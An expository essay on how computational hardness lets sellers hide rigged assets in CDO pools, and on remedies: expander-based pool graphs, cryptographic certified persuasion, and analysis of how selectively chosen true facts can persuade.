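A buyer with unlimited computation is safe at any size. She checks every possible set of 2n classes to see whether it is over-represented in a group of pools. She doesn't have to know which classes are bad, because if no set is over-represented, the bad one isn't either. A randomly filled portfolio almost never fails this check, so an honest seller is unlikely to be wrongly accused, and a dishonest seller who fails it cannot plausibly blame chance. With 10,000 classes of which 200 may be bad, she has about 10⁴²⁴ sets to check.

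Like the honest lottery operator, an honest seller cannot spare the buyer the work of checking by proving that his pools are clean. Barak wrote in the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a 2009 Princeton CITP blog post about the result, that nobody knows a short proof that a graph has no dense subgraph. For certain sizes, such proofs do not exist in the worst case if NP ≠ coNP, the standard conjecture that some true statements of this kind have no short proofs.

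Detection is easier once borrowers have defaulted, and in the simple model it is trivial. All 100 mortgages in each bad class have failed, and the chance of that in a good class is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the buyer can identify the bad classes and look up which pools contain them. Arora and colleagues therefore consider a blurred version, in which good classes have default rates anywhere from 20 to 80 percent and bad ones from 50 to 80 percent. Bad classes still have a higher average rate, at 65 percent against 50, but half of the good classes have rates in the same range as the bad ones. The limit on defaults must also be low enough for many honest pools to fail. Otherwise, the buyer could detect the tampering from the list of failed pools.

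Arora, Barak and colleagues prove in *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives* that, in a related model where pool sizes vary, a buyer who cannot feasibly find the trap before the defaults cannot find it afterwards either. The slides for the paper conclude that a buyer seems to have no way to prove in court that the seller cheated. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that she cannot tell which pools the seller rigged. She can easily tell that the portfolio is not random, because the rigged pools in that model contain extra mortgages.

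The buyer can also check for cheating by counting how many securities fail. If 105 fail where honest pooling would have produced at most about eight failures, she has strong statistical evidence of cheating, even without finding the hidden bad assets. This assumes that she has the default rates right and that defaults in different classes are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold during a housing crash, and the seller can blame the economy for the failures.

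### The dense-subgraph assumption since 2010

The result rests on a hardness assumption about two ways of drawing the graph. In one, every pool gets lines to D random classes. In the other, someone first picks a secret group of m pools and 2n classes, and then gives each secret pool d of its D lines to classes in the group. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two apart with any fixed advantage, as long as

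- the M pools together contain many more mortgages than there are classes;
- n is well above √N, and m is well above √M;
- d is about √D, up to logarithms;
- (md²/n)² is far below MD²/N.

This is an average-case assumption, which is what a deceiver needs. The Princeton CITP post justified the result by citing the NP-completeness of the densest-subgraph problem, but NP-completeness only implies worst-case hardness. Arora and colleagues also chose almost the strongest version of the assumption that the algorithms of the time allowed. Any better algorithm would force the seller to plant a smaller trap and so gain less.

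*Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) gave the main algorithm they had to account for. In a graph with v vertices, it looks for the k vertices with the most lines between them. The set it finds has at least about 1/v^(1/4) as many lines as the best set, so on a graph with 10,000 vertices it may find only about a tenth of the maximum. This was still the best known guarantee in 2023, according to *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (Jones, Potechin and colleagues).

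Faster methods exist for the similar problem of finding the densest subgraph of any size. *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (2026) finds a nearly optimal answer in time proportional to the size of the graph. This doesn't help the buyer, because density here means lines per vertex, and a rigged pool has only about √D of its D lines inside the trap. The whole portfolio is denser than the trap by this measure, so maximizing density wouldn't single out the trap. The buyer's problem is hard because it requires finding a small group that is dense for its size.

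Few hardness proofs exist, even for the worst case. According to *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026), nobody has shown that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 1.001 of the best k vertices. The stronger results rely on other assumptions. *A Survey on the Densest Subgraph Problem and Its Variants* (2023) cites a proof by Manurangsi that rules out approximation within a factor only slightly smaller than any fixed power of v, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the October 2026 claims to have refuted that hypothesis are correct, the proof is no longer evidence that the problem is hard.

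Most of the evidence for the average case consists of proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail. Jones and colleagues proved this for sum-of-squares, a powerful family of optimisation methods that includes the algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues. Their theorem covers planted groups of up to about √v vertices, so it doesn't apply to the seller's groups, which have to be larger. Above √v, methods based on the eigenvalues of the graph can find groups that the algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues would miss. The last condition in the list above makes the trap too faint for the methods of this sort that Arora and colleagues considered to detect.

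Other proofs concern low-degree tests, which are polynomials of limited degree in the lines of the graph. Counting small patterns, such as loops of four lines, is one such test. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) reports that these tests fail for planted groups both smaller and larger than √v if the extra density is small enough. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for a bipartite assumption that Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed in 2010 as a basis for encryption. This assumption is close to the one the mortgage result needs but uses smaller planted groups. Ghosal and colleagues add that nobody has derived it from the planted clique conjecture, a much older assumption about how hard it is to find a hidden group whose members are all connected.

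In 2026 this kind of evidence came into question. Many researchers had conjectured that if low-degree tests fail on a symmetric problem with some added noise, every polynomial-time algorithm fails too. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructed a counterexample, a distribution over graphs that low-degree tests cannot distinguish from random at all but that a quick linear algebra calculation can. The calculation exploits the algebraic structure of an error-correcting code, and a planted dense subgraph has no comparable structure. Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, note that the low-degree method has correctly predicted when known algorithms can detect planted dense subgraphs. They also prove that for some planted patterns, if low-degree tests fail, no test works once there is noise. However, in graphs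 with more than about one line per vertex, their theorem applies only to tree-like patterns, so it does not cover a dense trap.

No one has refuted the assumption since 2010, and it has more support now than it had then, but researchers have scrutinized it much less than the hardness of factoring. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the shorter account, called the assumption less standard than P ≠ NP and described this as the tradeoff for a realistic model.

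### Buyers who know that they cannot check

A seller can profit from rigging a pool only if buyers pay the price of a random portfolio. If a buyer understands that she cannot tell rigged pools from honest ones, and that a seller with bad mortgages would rig them, she should assume the worst and pay less. *Technical Perspective* distinguishes buyers who are fooled from buyers who know not to trust sellers. Buyers of the second kind can always walk away, so the harm is lost trades, and it falls on sellers, including honest ones.

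Arora and colleagues work this out in a version of DeMarzo's model. The seller needs cash, so a mortgage worth $1 is worth only δ = $0.90 to him if he keeps it. He can show confidence in his securities by keeping part of them, since a seller with bad ones would rather get rid of everything. Let f be what the securities are worth, as the seller knows, and f₀ the least they could be worth given what buyers can verify. In equilibrium he sells the fraction

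q = (f/f₀)^(−1/(1−δ)) = (f/f₀)⁻¹⁰

and buyers infer f from q. The wider the gap between f and f₀, the more he has to keep.

In Arora and colleagues' example, the seller has an average number of bad classes, n is a tenth of N, and each good class is now worth $1. The fractions sold in the table follow from the formula, and the loss figures come from their paper. Values are fractions of what all N classes would be worth if none were bad. For the two rows with many pools, they chose f and f₀ for illustration and did not derive them from particular pool sizes.

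| What the seller offers | f₀ | f | Fraction sold | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpooled mortgages | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31% | 6.2% |
| One large pool, senior tranche | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Many pools, buyers can check | 0.75 | 0.76 | 88% | 2.3% |
| Many pools, buyers cannot check | 0.60 | 0.80 | 6% | 8.5% |

A seller who sold nothing would lose 9 percent, so pools that buyers can't check leave him almost as badly off as having no market. He would do better to sell the mortgages unpooled. Given the choice, he would presumably do that or merge everything into one pool, but the model requires him to offer many. It also assumes that he keeps the same fraction of every pool. Arora and colleagues conjecture that he could not do better by keeping different fractions of different pools, and they check two examples but have no proof.

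They also answer the objection that a bank would not cheat because it has a reputation to protect. In their slides, they concede that a strong enough reputation can solve any lemon problem, and say that their model describes what happens without it. They then quote Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their own shareholders. Reputation should work better against rigged pools than the difficulty of finding a trap suggests, because investors can compare how often a bank's pools fail with what it promised, without knowing which pools it rigged. But investors learn the failure rate only after years of defaults, by which time the bank may have sold thousands more pools.

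In the discussion below the Princeton CITP post, Keith Irwin noted that the paper gives no running times for CDOs of the size that banks actually sold, and that a buyer might be able to approximate the price well enough without solving the problem exactly. Barak agreed that he and his coauthors hadn't studied real derivatives, but said that real products are more complicated than the model, which he expected to make pricing harder. He also said that the assumption covers the typical instances that arise in the model. If the assumption holds, a buyer in a large market can't feasibly approximate the price that well, because a good enough estimate would let the buyer tell rigged portfolios from honest ones. The assumption doesn't address running times, though, and the pair-counting example shows that this objection is serious for 1,000 pools.

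### Evidence from the market

Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, found that mortgage-backed securities from more complex deals defaulted more often. This could happen because sellers used complexity to hide bad loans, or because issuers with weak loans wrote complicated contracts that investors didn't bother to read. In the second case, a more diligent buyer could have understood the contracts with enough effort and avoided the loss. The correlation between complexity and default doesn't show whether a document would take a week to analyse or is beyond what any computer could analyse.

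Disagreement over prices has the same problem. The account in *Communications of the ACM* cites research in which sophisticated investment banks valued the same product as much as 17 percent apart, and suggests that the banks were using different models and assumptions. The mortgage result assumes that buyers have the correct model, so this disagreement is not evidence for the result. Arora and colleagues cite other economists who showed that the price of a CDO is very sensitive to small errors in estimated default risk, which could explain much of the mispricing before 2008 without any rigging.

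In the best-known case of alleged rigging, the US Securities and Exchange Commission claimed in 2010 that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, a short-seller, to choose particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. The buyers, ABN Amro and IKB Deutsche Industriebank, lost almost $1 billion within months. They did not know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages, and could not have found out with more computing power.

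Sellers at the time had little need for a computationally hard problem to hide bad assets. Rating agencies priced CDOs by simulating random defaults, and Barak noted that such simulations miss planted subgraphs, even those that better algorithms would find. There was also no public record of which loans were in which products, so most buyers could not have drawn the graph.

Arora and colleagues warn that their theory may be hard to test empirically, and the difficulty would remain even if every record became public. Suppose researchers searched the full list of pools for traps. If an efficient algorithm found one, they would have shown that the seller cheated, but also that a buyer with the same records and algorithm could have caught him. If the search found nothing, the pools might contain no traps, or the traps might be too well hidden to find.

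## Rules that take the sender's advantage away

The mortgage buyer loses because she cannot search the seller's portfolio for a trap. A regulator who cannot speed up her search can still prescribe how the seller fills the pools. If a sender has promised to randomise, a protocol can hide the result of the draw from him until the receiver has it. Neither rule requires the receiver to compute more than she already can.

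### A prescribed pool graph

In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, Zuckerman (2019, revised from a 2011 conference paper) takes the choice of graph away from the seller. A public graph fixes which numbered slots go into which pools, and the seller decides only which of his assets gets which number. The buyer checks that the portfolio matches the graph, which takes time proportional to the graph's size.

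This works because it is easier to build a graph with no dense subgraphs than to check that someone else's graph has none. It also gives the honest seller a short proof that his pools contain no trap, which he lacked in Arora and colleagues' model. The proof is a theorem about the graph, and it holds however he numbers his assets.

Suppose there are N assets and M pools of D assets each. From here on, d is the number of pools that each asset enters, so Nd = MD. The seller knows that ℓ of the assets are lemons. If a pool pays out x, its [a, b] tranche receives min(x, b) − min(x, a), which is the part of the payment between a and b. Let V(L) be the total expected value of the [a, b] tranches of all M pools when the lemons occupy the set of slots L. Zuckerman calls the pools a pseudorandom derivative family for ℓ lemons, with error ε, if

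|V(L) − V(L′)| ≤ ε M(b − a)

for every two sets L and L′ of ℓ slots. The quantity M(b − a) is the most that these tranches could ever pay. "Pseudorandom" has nothing to do with feasible tests here. It means that the seller's best placement of the lemons does little more harm than a random one.

The definition covers only the part of the lemon cost that comes from strategic placement. If every asset is a lemon, there is nothing to rearrange and the error is zero, but the buyer still loses as much as she would under any other rule.

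### From expansion to a bound on the loss

Zuckerman uses graphs called expanders, in which any small set of assets reaches many different pools. More precisely, every set S of at most ℓ_max assets reaches at least (d − Δ)|S| pools, where |S| is the number of assets in S. Since d|S| lines leave S, Δ limits how much the assets' pools can overlap.

A unique neighbour of a set S of assets is a pool that contains exactly one asset from S. In a unique-neighbour expander, every set S of at most ℓ_max assets has at least γ|S| unique neighbours, for some fixed γ. If every such set reaches at least (d − Δ)|S| pools, then each has at least (d − 2Δ)|S| unique neighbours.

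To prove this, we set aside one line from S to each pool that S reaches. This uses at least (d − Δ)|S| of the d|S| lines, so at most Δ|S| are left over. Every pool with two or more assets from S has at least one leftover line, so there are at most Δ|S| such pools. Therefore at least (d − Δ)|S| − Δ|S| = (d − 2Δ)|S| pools have exactly one asset from S.

Let δ be the difference between the expected payments of a good asset and a lemon. Replacing a good asset with a lemon lowers the expected value of a pool's tranche by between 0 and δ. The ℓ lemons fill dℓ places in the pools, so the lemons lower the tranches' total expected value by between 0 and dℓδ. Moving the lemons therefore cannot change this total by more than dℓδ, which Zuckerman calls the trivial bound.

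The lemma gives a tighter bound. At least (d − 2Δ)ℓ of the places are in pools with no other lemon, and a lone lemon costs the tranche the same amount whichever pool it is in. The seller's choice can affect only the other places, at most 2Δℓ of them, which each cost between 0 and δ. The total cost can therefore change by at most 2Δℓδ, which is 2Δ/d times the trivial bound.

Zuckerman's argument doesn't need the assumption, made by Arora and colleagues, that defaults are independent. A common factor such as the state of the housing market can affect all the assets at once. Zuckerman requires only that the joint behaviour of the assets in a pool depends on how many of them are lemons, and that in every state of the market a good asset is at least as likely as a lemon to reach any given payment. Without the second condition, he proves a weaker bound.

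### An example with 16,384 pools

Zuckerman takes his graphs from a construction by Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan, which in a simple case consists of points and lines. Label each asset with a pair (s, t) and each pool with a pair (x, y). The four coordinates come from a finite field with 128 elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. There are then 128² = 16,384 assets and as many pools. Asset (s, t) enters pool (x, y) if

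y = s + tx.

Each asset enters 128 pools, one for each value of x, and each pool contains 128 assets. Two assets share at most one pool, just as two different lines cross at most once.

For up to eight lemons, the general formula gives Δ = 7, so 2Δ/d = 14/128, or about 11 percent. Suppose a good asset pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and a lemon never pays, so δ = 1/2. Eight lemons reduce the pools' total expected payment by 8 × 128 × 1/2 = 512, wherever the seller puts them. But he keeps the junior tranches, so he wants to concentrate the lemons until the losses reach the senior tranches he has sold. Under the trivial bound, he could change the value of the senior tranches by up to 512. The prescribed graph lowers this limit to 56. Counting directly lowers it to 28, because each lemon shares at most 7 of its 128 pools with the other seven.

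A seller who could choose his own graph could put all eight lemons into the same 128 pools. Under the prescribed graph, at most one pool can contain all eight, and if one does, no other pool contains more than one lemon. The buyer checks that the seller has complied by comparing about two million entries with the published list.

### Why the graph has to be prescribed

Most graphs are excellent expanders, so a seller who filled his pools at random would probably treat the buyer fairly, but he would have difficulty proving it. Kunisky and Yu (2024), in *Computational hardness of detecting graph lifts and certifying lift-monotone properties*, study random bipartite graphs with equal numbers of vertices on the two sides and d lines at each vertex. Very small sets in such a graph typically have close to d − 1 neighbours per member, but the best known efficient certificate guarantees only about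 d/2. They show that, for infinitely many values of d, no polynomial-time method can do better if random graphs are hard to tell from graphs built by copying a small, carefully chosen graph many times and joining the copies at random, with some noise added. That hardness is a conjecture, which they support by proving that one family of optimisation methods fails to tell the two kinds of graph apart.

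A guarantee of d/2 is useless to the buyer, because Δ is then d/2 and the lemma's lower bound on unique neighbours, d − 2Δ, is 0. With an explicit construction, the guarantee comes from a proof about the whole family of graphs, so nobody has to test each graph.

Better constructions have appeared since Zuckerman's paper. In the construction he mainly uses, the number of pools per asset has to grow slowly with the size of the market, and he has to split overfull pools to make them all the same size. *Explicit Lossless Vertex Expanders* (Hsieh, Lubotzky and colleagues, 2025) gives the first explicit graphs with a fixed number d of lines per vertex in which small sets on both sides expand almost perfectly. Pools built from these graphs are all the same size from the start. However, the buyer needs expansion only on the asset side, which a 2002 construction already achieved with a fixed number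 of lines. The new theorem also holds only for "sufficiently large" d, so it does not give a regulator a specific graph for a market of a given size.

### Too many lemons, and nobody to impose the graph

The main limit is on how many pools each asset may enter. Each of ℓ lemons can have nearly d pools to itself only if ℓd is smaller than M, so the average pool must contain less than one lemon. In Arora and colleagues' example, 200 bad classes each supply mortgages to 100 of the 1,000 pools, so the average pool contains 20 bad mortgages. If we treat each class as an asset, as Zuckerman suggests, the method could protect that market against at most nine bad classes. Protecting it against all 200 would require each class to enter no more than four pools. Arora and colleagues' hardness assumption also requires the number of bad classes to be well above √N, so their hardness result and this method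 apply to the same market only if each pool has far fewer than √N assets.

Even below the limit, the guarantee weakens as the number of lemons grows. With 64 lemons in the example of points and lines, the direct count limits the seller only to about half of the trivial bound. Zuckerman suggests that other graphs, related to randomness extractors, might work when each asset enters many pools, but he leaves open both this question and the case of CDOs backed by other CDOs.

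Someone also has to impose the graph. Zuckerman suggests that a regulator could require it, or that sellers could adopt it to attract buyers. An honest seller has a clear reason to adopt it if he would otherwise have to keep most of his securities to show that they are good. Either way, the contents of every pool would have to be public, which they were not before 2008.

### Certified draws that the sender can still suppress

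Zuckerman also considers letting the seller fill his pools at random, using a cryptographic hash of the current time. He rejects this because the seller could try many different times and many ways of numbering his assets, then keep the result that suited him, all while following the announced procedure.

Azar addresses the same problem for a sender who promises to randomise a signal. Suppose a regulator tests a bank that is sound with probability 0.6. Depositors leave their money in if they think the probability that the bank is sound is at least 0.8, and the regulator always wants them to. The regulator's best rule, by the same calculation as the prosecutor's, is to pass every sound bank and 3/8 of weak ones. It then passes 75 percent of banks, and 80 percent of those are sound.

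Suppose that each published result comes with a certificate proving that the announced rule produced it. If the regulator sees the result before publishing it, it can discard a fail and draw again. A weak bank has about a 90 percent chance of at least one pass in five draws, and the certificate on that pass is genuine. Depositors who assume each certified pass came from a single draw leave their money in 96 percent of banks, although only 62 percent of the banks that pass are sound. Depositors who expect the regulator to redraw withdraw from every bank, including the sound ones.

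Limiting the regulator to one draw would not fully solve the problem, because the regulator could still withhold a failing result and blame the silence on a delay.

### Hiding the draw from its sender

Azar calls his remedy receiver-private certified persuasion, and defines it by describing what a trusted mediator would do:

1. The mediator draws the bank's state ω from the prior and tells the regulator what it is.
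2. The mediator draws a signal s from the announced rule π(s | ω) and sends it to the depositors.
3. The regulator learns nothing about s beyond what ω and the rule already imply, and the depositors learn nothing about ω beyond what s implies.

A real protocol replaces the mediator with encrypted messages between the parties. It must produce the right signal when both sides follow it, and it must not let a cheating party gain anything it could not have gained with the mediator. To test the second requirement, Azar asks whether an efficient program could fake everything the cheating party sees, using only what the mediator would have told that party. If no polynomial-time observer can tell the fake messages from the real ones, the real messages contain nothing else the party can use.

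For a stress test, the bank would commit cryptographically to its balance-sheet data, and an auditor or the regulator would confirm that the data are correct. The protocol would then apply the disclosure rule and send the signal and its certificate directly to depositors or post them on a public bulletin board. The cryptography does not check that the data are correct, so a bank that deceives its auditor also deceives its depositors.

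### Why this amounts to secure two-party computation

Azar proves that receiver-private certified persuasion is equivalent to random oblivious transfer. In this protocol, the sender gets two random strings, X₀ and X₁. The receiver gets B, the result of a fair coin toss, and the string it selects. The sender does not find out which string the receiver got, and the receiver learns nothing about the other one.

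Oblivious transfer follows from persuasion in one step. Let the state be a pair of random strings, and let the signalling rule pick one at random and report it, along with whether it is the first or the second. The sender sees both strings, but the protocol hides from him which one the receiver has.

The other direction begins by using random strings to let the receiver choose privately between two messages, M₀ and M₁. Suppose she holds X₁ and wants M₀. She tells the sender that her string and the message she wants have different numbers, which reveals nothing about her choice because he doesn't know which string she has. He then adds X₀ to M₁ and X₁ to M₀, bit by bit, and sends both results. Each message is unreadable without the string added to it, so she can decode M₀ but not M₁. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987) and Kilian (1988) showed that this kind of private choice is enough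 to carry out any efficient two-party computation securely. The mediator's task of drawing a state and a signal is one such computation.

The proof that persuasion yields oblivious transfer relies on the sender never learning the draw. In a real stress test, the regulator would read the published result along with everyone else, so the draw would only have to stay secret until then. Azar's theorem does not show that this temporary secrecy also requires secure two-party computation.

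Oblivious transfer follows from several standard assumptions, including the hardness of factoring and of certain lattice problems, so if one failed, the regulator could switch to another. But nobody knows how to build it from one-way functions alone, so the regulator needs a stronger assumption to keep its promise than the lottery operator needs to make his record unreadable. Zuckerman's bound needs no hardness assumption because it holds even against a seller with unlimited computing power. His rule fixes the form of the seller's offer and hides nothing from the seller, while Azar's protocol lets the sender choose any efficient signalling rule but hides one random draw from him.

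### What a public abort still allows

No protocol can force the regulator to take part, so Azar also defines a version in which the regulator sees the bank's state before choosing to continue or abort. If it aborts, the depositors see a public default outcome. The mediator draws the signal only if the regulator continues, so the regulator can abort because the bank is weak but not because the bank has failed the test.

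In the example, the regulator gains nothing by aborting if depositors respond by withdrawing, because a weak bank keeps its deposits with probability 3/8 if the regulator continues. If depositors instead treated every abort as a harmless technical fault and left their money in, the regulator would abort for every weak bank. The protocol therefore relies on depositors to treat an abort as bad news, which is a much easier inference than the ones receivers could not make in the earlier cases.

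In this example, depositors who already expect the regulator to suppress bad draws gain nothing from the protocol. After a pass they are indifferent between staying and withdrawing, so on average they do no better than if they withdrew from every bank. The regulator benefits because it now keeps deposits in 75 percent of banks instead of none. The protocol protects only depositors who would have taken a selected pass at face value. A sender can also make the promise credible without cryptography. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, shows that a sender can reach the same payoff by committing to a secretly drawn schedule of penalties, if someone can verify the state afterwards.

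### Earlier uses of players' limits

Game theorists and cryptographers had already used limits on computation to reach better outcomes in games. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Dodis, Halevi and Rabin considered the game of Chicken, in which two players each yield or dare. Both get 4 if they both yield and 0 if they both dare. If only one dares, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. A trusted mediator can pick one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, and tell each player only his own move. Neither player then gains by disobeying alone, and each gets 3⅓ on average. The best fair arrangement based on the game's Nash equilibria gives them 3 each.

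Two players with unlimited computation cannot in general replace the mediator by talking to each other. Dodis and colleagues showed that two polynomial-time players can, because they can run a secure protocol whose messages neither can decode. If one player stops early, the other punishes him by choosing the move that most limits his payoff. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen objected in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (2013) that this threat may be empty, since carrying it out can also hurt the punisher. They proved that in some games no protocol can reproduce the mediator's payoffs without empty threats. The problem is that one player may see his recommendation before the other sees his, and quit if he dislikes it. Azar's sender receives no output, so he cannot quit in response to one.

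*Cryptographically Blinded Games* (Hubáček and Park, 2014) describes a protocol that stops players from reacting to their recommendations. Each player receives an encrypted move and plays it without being able to read it. He cannot back out of a bad recommendation because he doesn't know it is bad, and the players reach payoffs that would otherwise require binding contracts. The protocol still needs a mediator, but anyone can verify the mediator's actions.

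## Searching for the most persuasive selection of true facts

A sender who cannot plant bad assets or redraw a signal may still choose which facts to report. Even if every fact he reports is true and the receiver understands them all, he can use his extra computing power to find the selection that moves her belief furthest in his favour.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats this as a search problem. The model has a finite list of possible states with prior probabilities π, and a claim E that is true in some states and false in others. The sender has N facts, each of which rules out some of the states. If he reports a selection R, the receiver crosses out every state that at least one of the reported facts rules out, and her belief in the claim becomes

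π(E | R) = π(remaining states where E is true) / π(all remaining states).

The problem is to decide whether any selection of true facts raises the receiver's belief to a target p. The receiver doesn't consider why the sender chose those facts, so Bayes plausibility does not limit what the sender can achieve.

Suppose someone has stolen goods from a warehouse. Ten employees (1 to 10) and ten contractors (A to J) had access, and an investigator thinks each is equally likely to be the thief. The contractors' lawyer wants her to believe that an employee did it. He knows five facts, such as the time of the theft and the door the thief used, and each fact clears some of the suspects.

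| Fact | Employees cleared | Contractors cleared | Belief in an employee's guilt from this fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | A, B, C | 6/13 = 46% |
| 2 | 1–4 | D, E, F | 6/13 = 46% |
| 3 | 1–4 | G, H, I | 6/13 = 46% |
| 4 | 5 | A, D, G | 9/16 = 56% |
| 5 | 6–10 | B | 5/14 = 36% |

If the lawyer says nothing, her belief stays at 50 percent. If he adds facts one at a time, he starts with fact 4, the only one that helps him by itself. It raises her belief to 56 percent, and he stops there because any second fact would lower it to 50 percent or less. But facts 1, 2 and 3 together leave only six employees and contractor J, which raises her belief to 6/7, or 86 percent. Each of these three facts hurts him by itself because it clears more employees than contractors, but together they help him because they all clear the same four employees and different contractors.

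This is the best of the 32 possible selections for the lawyer, who has used three true facts to make the investigator 86 percent sure of something false. All five facts together would clear everyone except J, who is the thief.

### Why the search can be hard

Wojtowicz claims that the problem is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are easy to check and that a fast method for finding them would also solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a selection involves crossing out the states it excludes and adding up the probabilities of the rest, which is quick because the model lists every state explicitly. But N facts allow 2ᴺ selections, too many to check one by one unless N is small.

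As Grastien (2025) points out in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, the published proof of the second part contains an error. The proof sets the target belief at 1, which is an easy case. If some selection of facts rules out every state in which the claim is false, then the full set does too, so the sender only has to check what happens if he reports everything. The proof confuses sets that have no element common to all of them with sets that don't overlap. For example, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no element common to all three, but any two of them overlap.

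Grastien gives a corrected proof with a target below 1. The proof starts from exact cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the groups in a list can be chosen so that every element is in exactly one chosen group. In the warehouse example, each of the n elements becomes a contractor, and each group becomes a fact that clears the contractors in it. Each fact also clears one employee for every contractor it clears, and no other fact clears those employees. One more employee and one more contractor remain suspects whatever the lawyer reports.

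The lawyer's target is the belief that results from clearing all n contractors and exactly n employees. Grastien chooses the prior probabilities so that the lawyer misses this target if he leaves any contractor uncleared. Clearing all n contractors also clears at least n employees, and it clears exactly n only if no two of the lawyer's facts clear the same contractor. The lawyer can therefore reach the target if and only if an exact cover exists.

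In an example with four elements and the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, Grastien's probabilities put the investigator's belief at 37.0 percent if the lawyer reports nothing. It is 50.8 percent if the lawyer reports the first and third facts, which both clear contractor 2, and 51.2 percent if he reports the first and second, which form an exact cover.

Wojtowicz concludes that persuasive messages are hard to discover but easy to adopt once someone else has supplied them, and suggests that this helps explain why law, politics and advertising need so much skilled labour. Once one lawyer has found the winning three facts, any other lawyer on the same side can repeat them without searching, so a better search gives a sender only a short lead over his rivals. The investigator can also easily confirm that the three facts imply a probability of 86 percent, but she cannot learn from this check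 how the missing facts would change her belief.

Wojtowicz also uses the result to explain why people are open to persuasion when all the relevant information is public. This explanation is less convincing, because an investigator who has all five facts doesn't need to search for a selection. She can go through the list of suspects once and find that only J is left. She would need someone else's selection only if she could not take in all the facts, or if there were too many states to list. In the second case, her difficulty is working out what the facts imply, as it was for the receivers in earlier sections.

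### Treating omissions as bad news

A receiver who does not have all the facts can ask why the sender left some out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. He can conceal data but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer, a result economists call unravelling. He describes his argument as essentially the same as the one Sanford Grossman gave in 1980.

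In the proof, the salesman can always reveal all his data, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must always equal the full-data estimate. The buyer achieves this by assuming the worst about anything the salesman withholds, which leaves the salesman no reason to withhold anything.

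If the investigator knows that the lawyer has five facts, she can protect herself in the same way without searching. If he shows her only three, she assumes that the other two clear every remaining employee, and she blames a contractor. A lawyer whose full file supported his case would hand it all over, so a better search would not help him.

This protection works only if the receiver can detect an omission. Milgrom notes that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. An omission may then mean that he is hiding something or that he has nothing more to report.

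For example, suppose the investigator has heard facts 1, 2 and 3 and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lawyer has camera footage of the thief. He would show her the footage if it showed an employee and hide it if it showed J. If an employee is guilty, he therefore shows no footage with probability 1/2, and if J is guilty he certainly shows none. With six employees and J still under suspicion, her belief that an employee did it should be

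(6 × 1/2) / (6 × 1/2 + 1) = 75 percent

instead of 86. If she puts the chance that he has footage at 90 percent, it drops to 37.5 percent. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a general version of this effect for the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. The more evidence she expects the sender to have, in a sense that Rappoport makes precise, the less favourably she responds to any report. Rappoport also cites research which found that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

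The calculation is short because only one item might be missing. If the lawyer may or may not have each of N facts, there are 2ᴺ possible files. For each file that contains the reported facts, the investigator has to solve the lawyer's search problem again, checking whether another selection from that file would have served him better than this report. His best selection also depends on how sceptical he expects her to be, and if his search is imperfect, she has to predict his mistakes. She could avoid this work by always assuming the worst, but then she would reject true claims from lawyers who have nothing more to report.

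The problem is much easier if the facts can be ranked. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N observations, each an independent indication of quality. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable observations and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. Both only need to sort a list. Ranking doesn't work for the warehouse facts, because fact 4 is the best one by itself but is not in the best selection.

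An opponent who has the same file can also protect the investigator. If the employees' lawyer knows all five facts, he can report the two his rival left out. Either lawyer can move her belief to what the full file implies by reporting everything, so neither can do better than that against a competent opponent, and neither has to search. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between senders is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed receiver unless the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

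### A prosecutor limited to concrete evidence

*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2024) studies a sender who can commit to a rule, like the prosecutor in the Kamenica–Gentzkow model, but can only present evidence that exists. The model has n possible states and specifies which pieces of evidence, called signals, are available in each. The judge again convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so when the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the chance of conviction still cannot exceed 60 percent.

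Finding the best rule is very hard in the worst case. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a conviction rate within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any fixed ε > 0. This holds even if each state has at most two available signals. The limit is nearly tight, because a simple method always gets within a factor of 2n. The hard part is choosing which signals should lead to conviction, since m signals allow 2ᵐ choices. Once the prosecutor has chosen, he can compute the best rule quickly by linear programming.

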